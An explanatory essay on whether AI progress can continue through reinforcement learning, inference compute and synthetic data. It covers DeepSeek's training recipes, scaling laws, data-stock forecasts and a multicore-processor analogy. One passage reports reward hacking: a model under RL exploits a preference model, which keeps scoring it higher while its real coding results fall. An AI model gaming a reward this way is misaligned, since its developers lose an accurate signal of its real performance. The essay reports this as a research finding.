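# Can AI progress continue by shifting to reinforcement learning, inference compute and synthetic data?

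## What goes into an AI model, and how the mix changed after 2024

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do newer agents that write software or operate websites for a user. Until about 2024, developers improved the models mainly by training larger ones on more human-written text, which is in limited supply. Since then, they have put increasing resources into having models practice tasks with checkable results, letting them reason longer when used, and training them on text written by other models. Researchers disagree about whether these methods can keep capabilities rising at the old pace or whether the new inputs will also run short.

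### From raw text to a working model

The first stage is pretraining. The training program feeds the model a very large body of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives unusually full figures for this stage, which used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for one hour). The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a maths problem, it may write another one.

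Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer requests. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model on these pairs with the same next-token method. These collections are tiny compared with the pretraining text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for its reasoning model R1. An earlier version of the model generated most of them, with DeepSeek sampling several solutions to each problem and keeping only the correct ones. Synthetic data, meaning training data generated by a model, is therefore already part of an ordinary training process.

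In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model towards the attempts that score well, so the model needs no example response to copy. In the older version, which developers used to make chatbots helpful and harmless, the score comes from a second model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. RL tends to push the trained model towards responses that the second model overrates. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a run in which the score kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell, and DeepSeek therefore used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage. The newer version, called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", takes the score from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or whether a program passes its tests.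 The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the name to work on a model called Tülu 3 in the autumn of 2024.

After training, people use the model, and its parameters no longer change. The computing it uses to respond is called inference compute. Every token it writes takes computing, so long reasoning takes more than a short reply, and each new request needs its own computing.

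In practice, laboratories repeat the middle stages, which they call post-training. R1 went through a small round of fine-tuning, then RL, then fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples, then RL again. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a more elaborate process for a later model. DeepSeek used RL to train a separate specialist in each of six fields, including mathematics and agentic coding. It then trained one model on the specialists' outputs (distillation) and finished with another round of RL. By then, the practice material had also spread well beyond exam problems. DeepSeek generated over 1,800 environments, which are simulated settings where a model has to search, write code or call other tools, and a program or a model scores each attempt.

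### One problem, sixteen attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* includes a maths problem small enough to follow through the whole process. For positive numbers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that add up to 17, Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²), with k running from 1 to n. The problem is to find the only positive whole number n for which Sₙ is also a whole number.

The answer is 12. Each square root is the length of a sloping step that goes up by 2k − 1 and across by aₖ. Together, the steps go up by n² (the sum of the first n odd numbers) and across by 17. The shortest route is a straight line, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). If that equals a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. Since 289 is 17 × 17, the only factors that work are 1 and 289, which gives n² = 144 and n = 12.

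Now suppose the problem turns up during RL. DeepSeek's settings for R1-Zero, a trial model that went straight from the base model to RL with no fine-tuning in between, were as follows. The model makes 16 separate attempts, or rollouts, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the attempts differ. The grader ignores the reasoning. It reads the final answer, which the model must put in a fixed format, and compares it with 12: a match earns 1 and anything else 0. (There is also a small reward for keeping to the format, which drops out of the comparison if all sixteen attempts do so.)

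If four of the 16 attempts reach the correct answer, 12, and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable. A cap limits how much a single update can gain from any one change in probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy. Each step covers 32 problems, or 512 attempts.

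Every line in an attempt gets the same score, so a muddled line in a correct solution becomes more probable along with the good ones, and it takes many attempts to average out such accidents. If all sixteen attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the problem provides no useful training signal. Training therefore needs tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and old tasks stop being useful as the model improves.

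R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps (about 5.3 million attempts). Its responses also grew longer, although nothing in the reward favored length. When DeepSeek doubled the permitted length late in the run, accuracy and length both jumped.

At inference, a model that answers the same problem in a few lines can get 12 if its first approach happens to be sound, but an early mistake carries through to the answer. The long solution that DeepSeek prints starts with the geometric picture, switches to calculus, arrives at √(n⁴ + 289), and then rechecks its steps because the result looks too simple. It tries both ways of factoring 289, rejects one, and substitutes n = 12 into the formula to confirm that it gives 145. DeepSeek's maths examples of this kind average about 6,100 tokens. Another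 way to use inference compute is to run the model many times and take the most common answer, which raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that models like the original GPT-4 gained little from instructions to think for longer, and that RL made the extra tokens useful. RL and inference compute therefore overlap as inputs, because much of the benefit of RL is the ability to turn inference compute into correct answers.

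### From o1 to GPT-5

Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from increasing pretraining by a factor of about a million, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The change can be dated fairly exactly to 12 September 2024, when the company announced o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed AIME accuracy rising with the computing used for RL and with the computing used for thinking at the time of use, but gave no amounts for either. In a single attempt, o1 scored 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o (9% in the announcement's appendix). A vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining, which is more or less the claim now in dispute.

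DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its training recipe, which OpenAI had withheld for o1. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the finished o1 and 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model. DeepSeek put the cost of its RL work at $294,000. Pretraining the base model had cost about $5.3 million at the same chip prices, so a laboratory could spend ten times as much on RL as DeepSeek did and still spend less on it than on pretraining.

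OpenAI was already increasing the compute it used for RL. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites a chart from the company's launch video in which o3, the successor to o1, used ten times o1's RL compute. Outside analysts disagree about which base model o3 was built on. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all use the base model of GPT-4o, while Redwood Research thinks o3 probably started from the somewhat newer GPT-4.1. On either account, the base model improved little and most of the gains came from RL.

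GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says it was widely seen as a disappointment. The blogger tmychow disagrees in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. He extrapolates from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 and finds GPT-4.5 on or above the pretraining trend. This is not strong evidence, because it extrapolates from one company's models to another's. But both views can be true, since a model can be as good as its pretraining predicts and still be poor value when a smaller model with more RL beats it at coding.

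GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest sign of the change. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. According to Epoch AI, most models until late 2024 used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. The new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. As an illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of post-training could now match $200 million plus $2 million. The factor of ten is Epoch AI's rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

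Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size and get the gains from both. RL on a larger model needs more experiments and more computing per attempt, good training tasks take a while to collect, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. This explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference that OpenAI has not confirmed.

The estimate for GPT-5 covers only the final training run, so it does not show that progress had become cheap. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The savings were also likely to be short-lived. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches pretraining in eight months,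 and scaling up RL then takes as much compute as scaling up any other part of training. This is largely why Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### How developers divide their computing

Most laboratories publish no breakdown between pretraining and RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* calls the public data on RL scaling thin, and most of it comes from DeepSeek.

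DeepSeek's post-training compute has risen steeply relative to pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training, about 0.2% of its pretraining. R1, a month later, used 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of its base model's pretraining, but 101,000 of those hours went into R1-Zero; training R1 itself and making its fine-tuning data took less than 2%. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a post-training budget above 10% of pretraining cost and lists too little spending on this stage among the main weaknesses of open models. For comparison, the RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think, an American open model from around the same time, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU-hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

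These are shares of chip time, and RL's share of arithmetic would be lower. RL spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pretraining gets 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL gets 5 to 20%. At the midpoints of these ranges, RL that takes a tenth of pretraining's GPU-hours performs a twentieth of its FLOP (arithmetic operations).

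The evidence on closed models consists of guesses and one second-hand report. Redwood Research guesses that the RL run for o3 took about as much chip time as the pretraining of GPT-4. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), from Digital Applied's marketing blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, disclosed using more compute for RL on its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. The blog also claims that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at frontier laboratories generally. One specialised coding model is not enough to support that claim, and the ratio of RL to pretraining compute depends as much on the size of the base model as on the amount of RL.

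*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes Chetan Rane, the executive in charge of RL environments at Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models. Rane said in February 2026 that more than half of Scale AI's training work involved RL, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier. This is a vendor's own figure, and it describes the mix of work that customers order, which may not reflect how they use their computing. The shift toward RL is still consistent with the other evidence.

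Developers also spend most of their money on work other than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of research computing at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, based on accounts they disclosed before going public. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of that experimentation now concerns RL, so this account of the shift is incomplete.

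Pretraining continued after 2024, and at DeepSeek it grew. DeepSeek-V4, which ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* dates to April 2026, was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*. That is over twice as many as V3. The larger version of V4 also activates 49 billion parameters for each token, compared with V3's 37 billion. By the usual rule of thumb, computation grows with active parameters times tokens, so this version's pretraining took nearly three times as much computation as V3's. DeepSeek then used RL to train specialist models and distilled them into one model, much as it had done with V3.2.

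A shortage of chips was part of the obstacle at the largest American laboratories in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. He said a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size the old trend implied for GPT-5, would have occupied around half of them for three months. He did not expect a run of that size before 2027.

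## Why one scarce input should slow progress

When chips or human text run short, one input stops growing while the others continue to grow. According to the bottleneck view, that is enough to slow progress. Adding more of the plentiful inputs still helps, but each addition helps less, and in the strongest version of the argument the total gain has a ceiling. Economists' standard terms for this apply to AI training almost unchanged.

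### What a small exponent costs

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. On a chart with logarithmic axes, it is the slope of the curve. If the output is a power of the input, the elasticity equals the exponent and is the same at every scale.

For language models, the usual output is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Some of the loss is irreducible, because no model could predict human writing perfectly. The rest falls as training compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.15 on the best-known estimates (derived below). Doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute, and halving it twice takes more than 8,000 times as much.

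Loss does not directly measure usefulness, and the returns to compute look better on other measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how this score rises with training compute. The estimate implies that each extra point takes about 17% more compute, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points. On both loss and the ECI, each step of equal size requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so steady progress needs inputs that grow exponentially. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures cited in the paper. An input that cannot keep growing exponentially could become a bottleneck.

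### The pretraining law with the data held fixed

The standard equation for pretraining comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The middle term is the penalty for a finite model, and the last term is the penalty for finite data.

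Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The best split is where shifting a little of the budget either way gains nothing, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. In practice this means growing both at about the same rate, with around 20 tokens for each parameter. DeepMind tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which had used the same compute on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Developers had been training their models on too little data, a mistake that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to an earlier scaling study, which extrapolated from the first part of training runs and so favored models that were too large.

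Putting the best choice into the equation shows that the reducible loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β), which is the 0.15 used above.

Suppose the text runs out and D stays fixed. The last term, the data term, does not depend on N, so a larger model cannot reduce it. At the compute-optimal point, this term makes up α/(α + β), or 55%, of the reducible loss, so a larger model can remove at most the other 45%. The table compares two ways of spending extra training compute, with the reducible loss set to 100 at the start.

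| Training compute | Larger model, same data | Model and data grown together |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | 100 |
| 10× | 75 | 70 |
| 100× | 64 | 49 |
| 1,000× | 59 | 35 |
| 1,000,000× | 55 | 12 |

A hundredfold increase spread over both inputs does more than an unlimited increase in model size alone. But the first tenfold increase loses little from the lack of new text (75 against 70), so a data bottleneck would cause a slowdown that is easy to miss at first and gets worse over several generations of models.

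The table assumes that the developer starts from the compute-optimal point, but many do not. Small models take little compute to run, so developers often train them on far more text than the rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists the smallest Llama 3 model at about 1,875 tokens per parameter. A developer in that position has already made the data term small and could still gain a good deal from a larger model.

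The equation's constants are also less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and found that the published constants fit it poorly and that the stated error ranges were implausibly narrow. With their own exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, halving the reducible loss takes about 47 times as much compute, rather than 90 times. A 2026 study of three other model families found smaller exponents, which raise the multiple to between about 430 and 960. The rate of improvement is therefore poorly known, although the rule of growing model and data together has held up well. The floor on loss exists for any positive exponents.

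### Complements and substitutes

Whether a scarce input matters depends on how easily something else can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Many combinations of model size and data give the same loss, but as a developer moves towards smaller models and more text, each lost parameter takes more tokens to replace. σ is the percentage change in the ratio of tokens to parameters, divided by the percentage change in this exchange rate, the number of tokens needed to replace each parameter. If the exchange rate rises by a larger percentage than the ratio, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. If it rises by a smaller percentage, σ is above 1 and they are substitutes.

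The Hoffmann law gives the value directly. The exchange rate is the effect on the loss of one more parameter divided by the effect of one more token:

(αA/N^(α+1)) / (βB/D^(β+1))

Suppose N falls by a small u percent, and D has to rise by v percent to keep the loss the same. The ratio D/N then rises by u + v percent, and the exchange rate rises by (1 + α)u + (1 + β)v percent. Dividing the first by the second gives

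σ = (u + v) / ((1 + α)u + (1 + β)v)

This is an average, so it lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β), which are 0.75 and 0.78 with DeepMind's exponents. At the compute-optimal point, u equals v and σ is 0.76. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, report the same figure and conclude that model size and data are complements.

The conclusion that model size and data are complements is only as strong as the evidence for the additive form of the law. With positive exponents, that form always gives a σ below 1, so no experimental results fitted with it could have shown the two to be substitutes.

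To see how much σ matters, it helps to use a function in which it stays constant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, state the general version, which they apply to a different pair of inputs (researchers and research compute, with estimates of σ from about zero to 2.6 depending on the model). With equal weights on inputs X and Y, output is

F = (½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½Y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

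and at σ = 1 it becomes the square root of X × Y. Fix the scarce input X at 1 and let Y grow. At σ = 0.5 the inner exponent is −1, so raising Y to 100 gives 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98. At σ = 2 the inner exponent is ½, and the same increase gives (0.5 + 5)², or about 30.

| σ | Output at Y = 10 | Output at Y = 100 | Output at Y = 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
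| 0.76 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 9 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

Output has a ceiling only if the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1. The bottleneck view is that the new inputs are complements to human text in this sense, so no amount of them will lift output past a fixed level. But even at an elasticity of 0.76, a hundredfold increase in the plentiful input brings output only about halfway to the ceiling, so progress could look normal for years. The 0.76 estimate is also for substitution between model size and pretraining data, not for how well RL or inference compute can replace either of them, which is what people now disagree about.

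Hao and Merrill ask what a profit-maximizing developer would do with a fixed stock of text. They simplify further by treating model size and data as perfect complements (σ = 0). The best model size then depends on the text and the training methods, and cheaper chips do not raise it. As chips improve, the developer spends less to train the same model. If developers were short of data, they could not justify increasing training compute fivefold a year. These results depend partly on the assumptions, which include a monopoly and free data. At σ = 0.76, a larger model still gains something from the same text, so the effect should be weaker.

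### How much human text there is

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated when a single training run would use all the public text that people have written. The estimates here are from the paper's 2024 revision.

One estimate of the text on the indexed web multiplies the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, then divides by four bytes per token. With the uncertainty in each figure included, this gives about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open training datasets, holds about 130 trillion. The whole web, including closed platforms that search engines cannot reach, has perhaps 3,100 trillion.

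The forecast assumes that only 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on. It also assumes that developers can train on the same text several times, and that this is equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. The two adjustments roughly cancel, leaving a usable stock of about 400 trillion tokens in 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate demand for text by averaging two projections. One continues the growth in dataset sizes since 2010, about 2.4 times a year. The other starts from forecasts of training compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. The stock of text grows by at most 10% a year. They project that demand will reach the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. A training run on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, fifty times the compute of the run that Josh You did not expect before 2027. If developers train on five times as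 many tokens per parameter as is compute-optimal, they would reach the limit about a year earlier and with much less compute.

Demand for text more than doubles every year, so even a large error in the estimated stock barely changes when it runs out. If there were twice as much text, it would last about ten months longer. Private messages and closed platforms would add about a year and a half, but developers would have to violate many people's privacy to get them. Paying people to write is no better, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

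The growth rate of demand matters more, and published figures show slower growth than the forecast assumed. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, and DeepSeek used just over twice as many for V4 in 2026, an increase of about 1.5 times a year. At that pace the stock would last into the 2030s. But two models from two companies are weak evidence, and the largest American laboratories do not publish their dataset sizes. Growth might also have slowed because good text became scarce sooner than the forecast predicted.

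Villalobos and colleagues forecast when one input will stop growing, but they do not predict that progress will stop. They think developers will probably get past the limit with synthetic data, data other than text and more efficient training.

### Chips can run short in several places

If developers find a replacement for human text, another input may become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues built a model of AI systems that help to improve AI, and it treats each input separately. In their model, capability depends on training compute, data and the efficiency of the training algorithms. Better algorithms come from human researchers, chips for running experiments, and AI models that do research, which need inference compute. Each link in this chain has an elasticity, and the elasticity of the whole chain is the product of these. If two links have elasticities of 0.8 and 0.5, the chain has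 an elasticity of 0.4. If the second drops to 0.01, the chain's elasticity falls to 0.008, and raising the first link's elasticity would make little difference.

Data is a bottleneck in this model if a lack of good material keeps better algorithms and more chips from raising capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against this from research suggesting that most algorithmic progress works like an increase in data. They also cite the blogger Beren Millidge, who argues that much of what people count as better algorithms is really better data. If Millidge is right, some past gains will not recur, because a developer can filter junk out of the web only once. The supply of post-training data looks easier to expand, and AI systems may help produce it.

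A shortage of training compute could slow progress in algorithms as well as models, because some methods help only in large training runs. According to one estimate in the paper, pretraining efficiency has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5 a year for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stops growing, capability cannot exceed T², even with perfect algorithms.

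Inference compute matters because a capable model can't do research without chips to run it on. If capability and inference compute are strong complements, better models will add little to research progress when inference compute grows slowly. Demand for inference compute is rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. A larger share for inference leaves a smaller share for experiments, which can also be a bottleneck if AI researchers produce ideas faster than the laboratory can test them.

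These elasticities can also fall as progress continues. Suppose a training process has two necessary steps, and its total compute is the sum of what each step uses. Overall efficiency A then follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. Apart from a constant factor, this is the σ = 0.5 row of the table above. While the steps are equally efficient, a 1% improvement in the second raises overall efficiency by about half a percent. If the second step becomes a hundred times as efficient while the first stays the same, overall efficiency not quite doubles, and a further 1% improvement in the second step adds only about a hundredth of a percent. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for this pattern, in which progress is rapid on whatever AI is good at improving, then stalls when the other step uses most of the compute. Such a spurt would be hard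 to distinguish from lasting progress while it was happening.

The model also allows progress to avoid this slowdown, because more capable systems earn more money, which developers can spend on chips and data. Whether this happens fast enough depends on numbers that nobody outside the laboratories has. The paper found no data on how much laboratories spend on inference for research, and notes that scaling laws for RL remain largely unpublished.

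### What a single-input analysis leaves out

The constants in a scaling law describe one training method at one time, and developers keep finding better methods. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Developers may also get more out of a fixed stock of text by repeating it or having a model rewrite it. A forecast that holds the constants fixed will therefore tend to place the slowdown too early.

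The form of the equation can also be wrong, and correcting it here makes the shortage look worse. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on four amounts of unique text, with as many passes over the text as worked best. Having less text raised the loss more for larger models, whereas under the Hoffmann law the increase would be the same for every model size. Xu and colleagues propose a law that puts model size and data inside one bracket, which reduces the typical error from 0.027 to 0.008. In the limit of a very large model, halving the reducible loss under their law takes 256 times as much unique text, compared with about 12 times under Hoffmann's exponent. A change of method can help, since training on randomly masked copies of the text alongside the originals had the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique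 text. But the factor of 256 is a poor guide to models the size of DeepSeek-V4, because the largest model in the experiments had 1.4 billion parameters and the largest dataset had 400 million tokens, some 80,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V4's.

A larger omission is that the Hoffmann pretraining law includes only parameters and training tokens, not RL, inference compute or training tasks. It predicts loss on ordinary text, which can stay the same while a model gets much better at solving problems. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, so the law makes the same prediction for both, yet R1 scored about twice as high on the AIME, a math exam. The new inputs may still be complements to pretraining, with a ceiling of their own, but the law can't show whether this is so because it was never fitted to any of them.

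## The case that new inputs keep progress on trend

Optimists mostly accept that each input brings diminishing returns, but they deny that capability depends on any one input for long. In their view, when gains from pretraining on human text slow, developers turn to another input that still brings large gains, and the overall trend continues. The argument spread in late 2024, after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, a reply from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares AI to the car industry about fifteen years earlier, when the environmental gains from better combustion engines were slowing but the first hybrids and electric cars were coming onto the market.

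### Changing what developers scale

The best-known version comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published a week after DeepSeek released R1, describes three ways AI improves. Developers can spend more on the same kind of training. In Amodei's made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Developers can also find more efficient methods, so that reaching 40% costs $5 million instead of $10 million. And "every once in a while" they change what they scale, as they did in 2024 when they began to scale RL on chains of reasoning as well as pretraining.

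Amodei guesses that better methods and hardware together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year. At that rate, the same money buys ten times as much effective training every 20 months. He says developers put all the savings into smarter models because these are worth so much more to them. In Hao and Merrill's model, by contrast, a developer that has run out of text spends less on training as chips improve. Amodei's whole argument depends on the assumption that developers always have another input to spend the money on.

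Little evidence supports the assumption. Amodei's history includes only one change of input, from pretraining alone to pretraining plus RL, which is too few to show how often such changes happen. The next one might come well after progress from RL has slowed.

### What happened to processors

Processors offer an older precedent. For decades, computers got faster largely because their processors ran at higher clock speeds, meaning more cycles per second. This had stopped by the mid-2000s. Higher clock speeds need more power, and chips already used so much that further increases made little economic sense, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). According to a Berkeley Lab article, people had expected 5 GHz chips by 2007 and about 8 GHz later, but speeds stayed at around 3 GHz. Manufacturers instead put several processor cores on each chip,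 and the total work a chip could do kept rising.

The multicore precedent fits AI fairly well in one respect. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues point out in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* that the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at the old rate. Manufacturers had a growing supply and needed another use for it. AI developers in 2024 could likewise expect more chips every year while good text was getting scarce, and RL and long reasoning gave them another way to use the chips. But extra cores depended on extra transistors, so the precedent gives no reason to expect progress to stay on trend if chips themselves run short.

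The comparison with processors fits less well on what kept improving. A program whose steps must run one after another can use only one core. *The Three Walls of Single Processor Performance*, a set of personal study notes, puts the growth of single-processor performance at about 52% a year from 1986 to 2002 and about 6% afterwards. Over a decade, 52% annual growth makes a processor 66 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times at 6%. The notes are a weak source for exact figures, but the Berkeley Lab article also reports that single-thread performance stalled.

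Most programs contain some work that can run in parallel and some that cannot. If the parallel share is p and there are n cores, the speed-up is

1/((1 − p) + p/n)

a formula known as Amdahl's law. When 95% of the work can run in parallel, 8 cores make the program about 6 times as fast and 64 cores about 15 times. No number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast. This is the same arithmetic as in a training process with two necessary steps, only one of which improves.

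In AI, tasks with checkable answers are the counterpart of parallel programs. Amodei himself says that RL greatly improves performance on "certain select, objectively measurable tasks", such as maths and coding competitions. If the comparison holds, progress on these tasks will stay fast while progress on others slows. Most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, so an average over many benchmarks could stay on trend and hide the slowdown on other tasks.

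Power had ended the rise in clock speeds, and it also limited the number of useful cores. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues explain that the energy efficiency of each transistor was improving much more slowly than before, so manufacturers could add cores only if the cores were slower, simpler or less heavily used. RL would have a similar problem if its gains turned out to depend on better pretraining.

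Software was another obstacle. The computer scientist David Patterson warned that the industry was assuming someone would solve parallel programming, which many people had tried and failed to do. Neural networks, however, split well across thousands of cores, which is why developers train them on graphics chips. Parallel hardware thus did more for new kinds of program than for many old ones, and something similar may happen with RL.

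### A new input is cheap while it is small

While a new input is a small share of the total cost, a developer can increase it many times with little effect on that total. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and RL costs 1. Using ten times as much RL raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. If RL already costs 100, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, or 5.5 times.

| RL cost before and after | Total before | Total after | Total multiplied by |
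|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 10 | 101 | 110 | 1.09 |
| 10 → 100 | 110 | 200 | 1.8 |
| 100 → 1,000 | 200 | 1,100 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 → 10,000 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 9.2 |

In early 2025, RL budgets were still small everywhere. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on RL for R1 (over three times DeepSeek's own figure), while leading labs often spent tens of millions on pretraining a model. Epoch AI expected much better results once labs raised their RL budgets by another few factors of ten.

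Amodei called this period a "crossover point" and did not expect it to last. Several companies could make good reasoning models only while the RL stage was cheap, and all were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold increases, or a year at the estimated pace of one every four months. By December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 had reached the second row of the table, with post-training that cost more than a tenth as much as its pretraining.

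The low base can therefore explain a burst of progress, such as the acceleration since 2024 that several measures show, but not a lasting trend. The arithmetic also leaves out how much each step improves the model, covering only its cost. In reply to Amodei, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that RL gives a model far less information per unit of computing than pretraining does.

The trend can last only if another cheap input is ready by the time RL becomes expensive. As a candidate, Epoch AI suggests training models to work together in groups, which would let developers add inference compute much as a company adds staff.

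### Turning inference compute into training data

Optimists also argue that the new inputs can feed one another. An unreliable model can produce reliable training data if something checks its answers. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of four has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. With a success rate of one in a hundred, the chance is still about 15%. The developer discards the failures and trains the next model on the successes, and that model may solve in one attempt a problem that used to take many.

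DeepSeek made most of R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples in this way. The solutions came from R1-Dev2, the model after the first RL stage. DeepSeek checked some of the answers with fixed rules and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare others with the correct answers. It also discarded solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, translation and other work. Making the data took 5,000 GPU-hours and cost about $10,000. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for the intermediate models.

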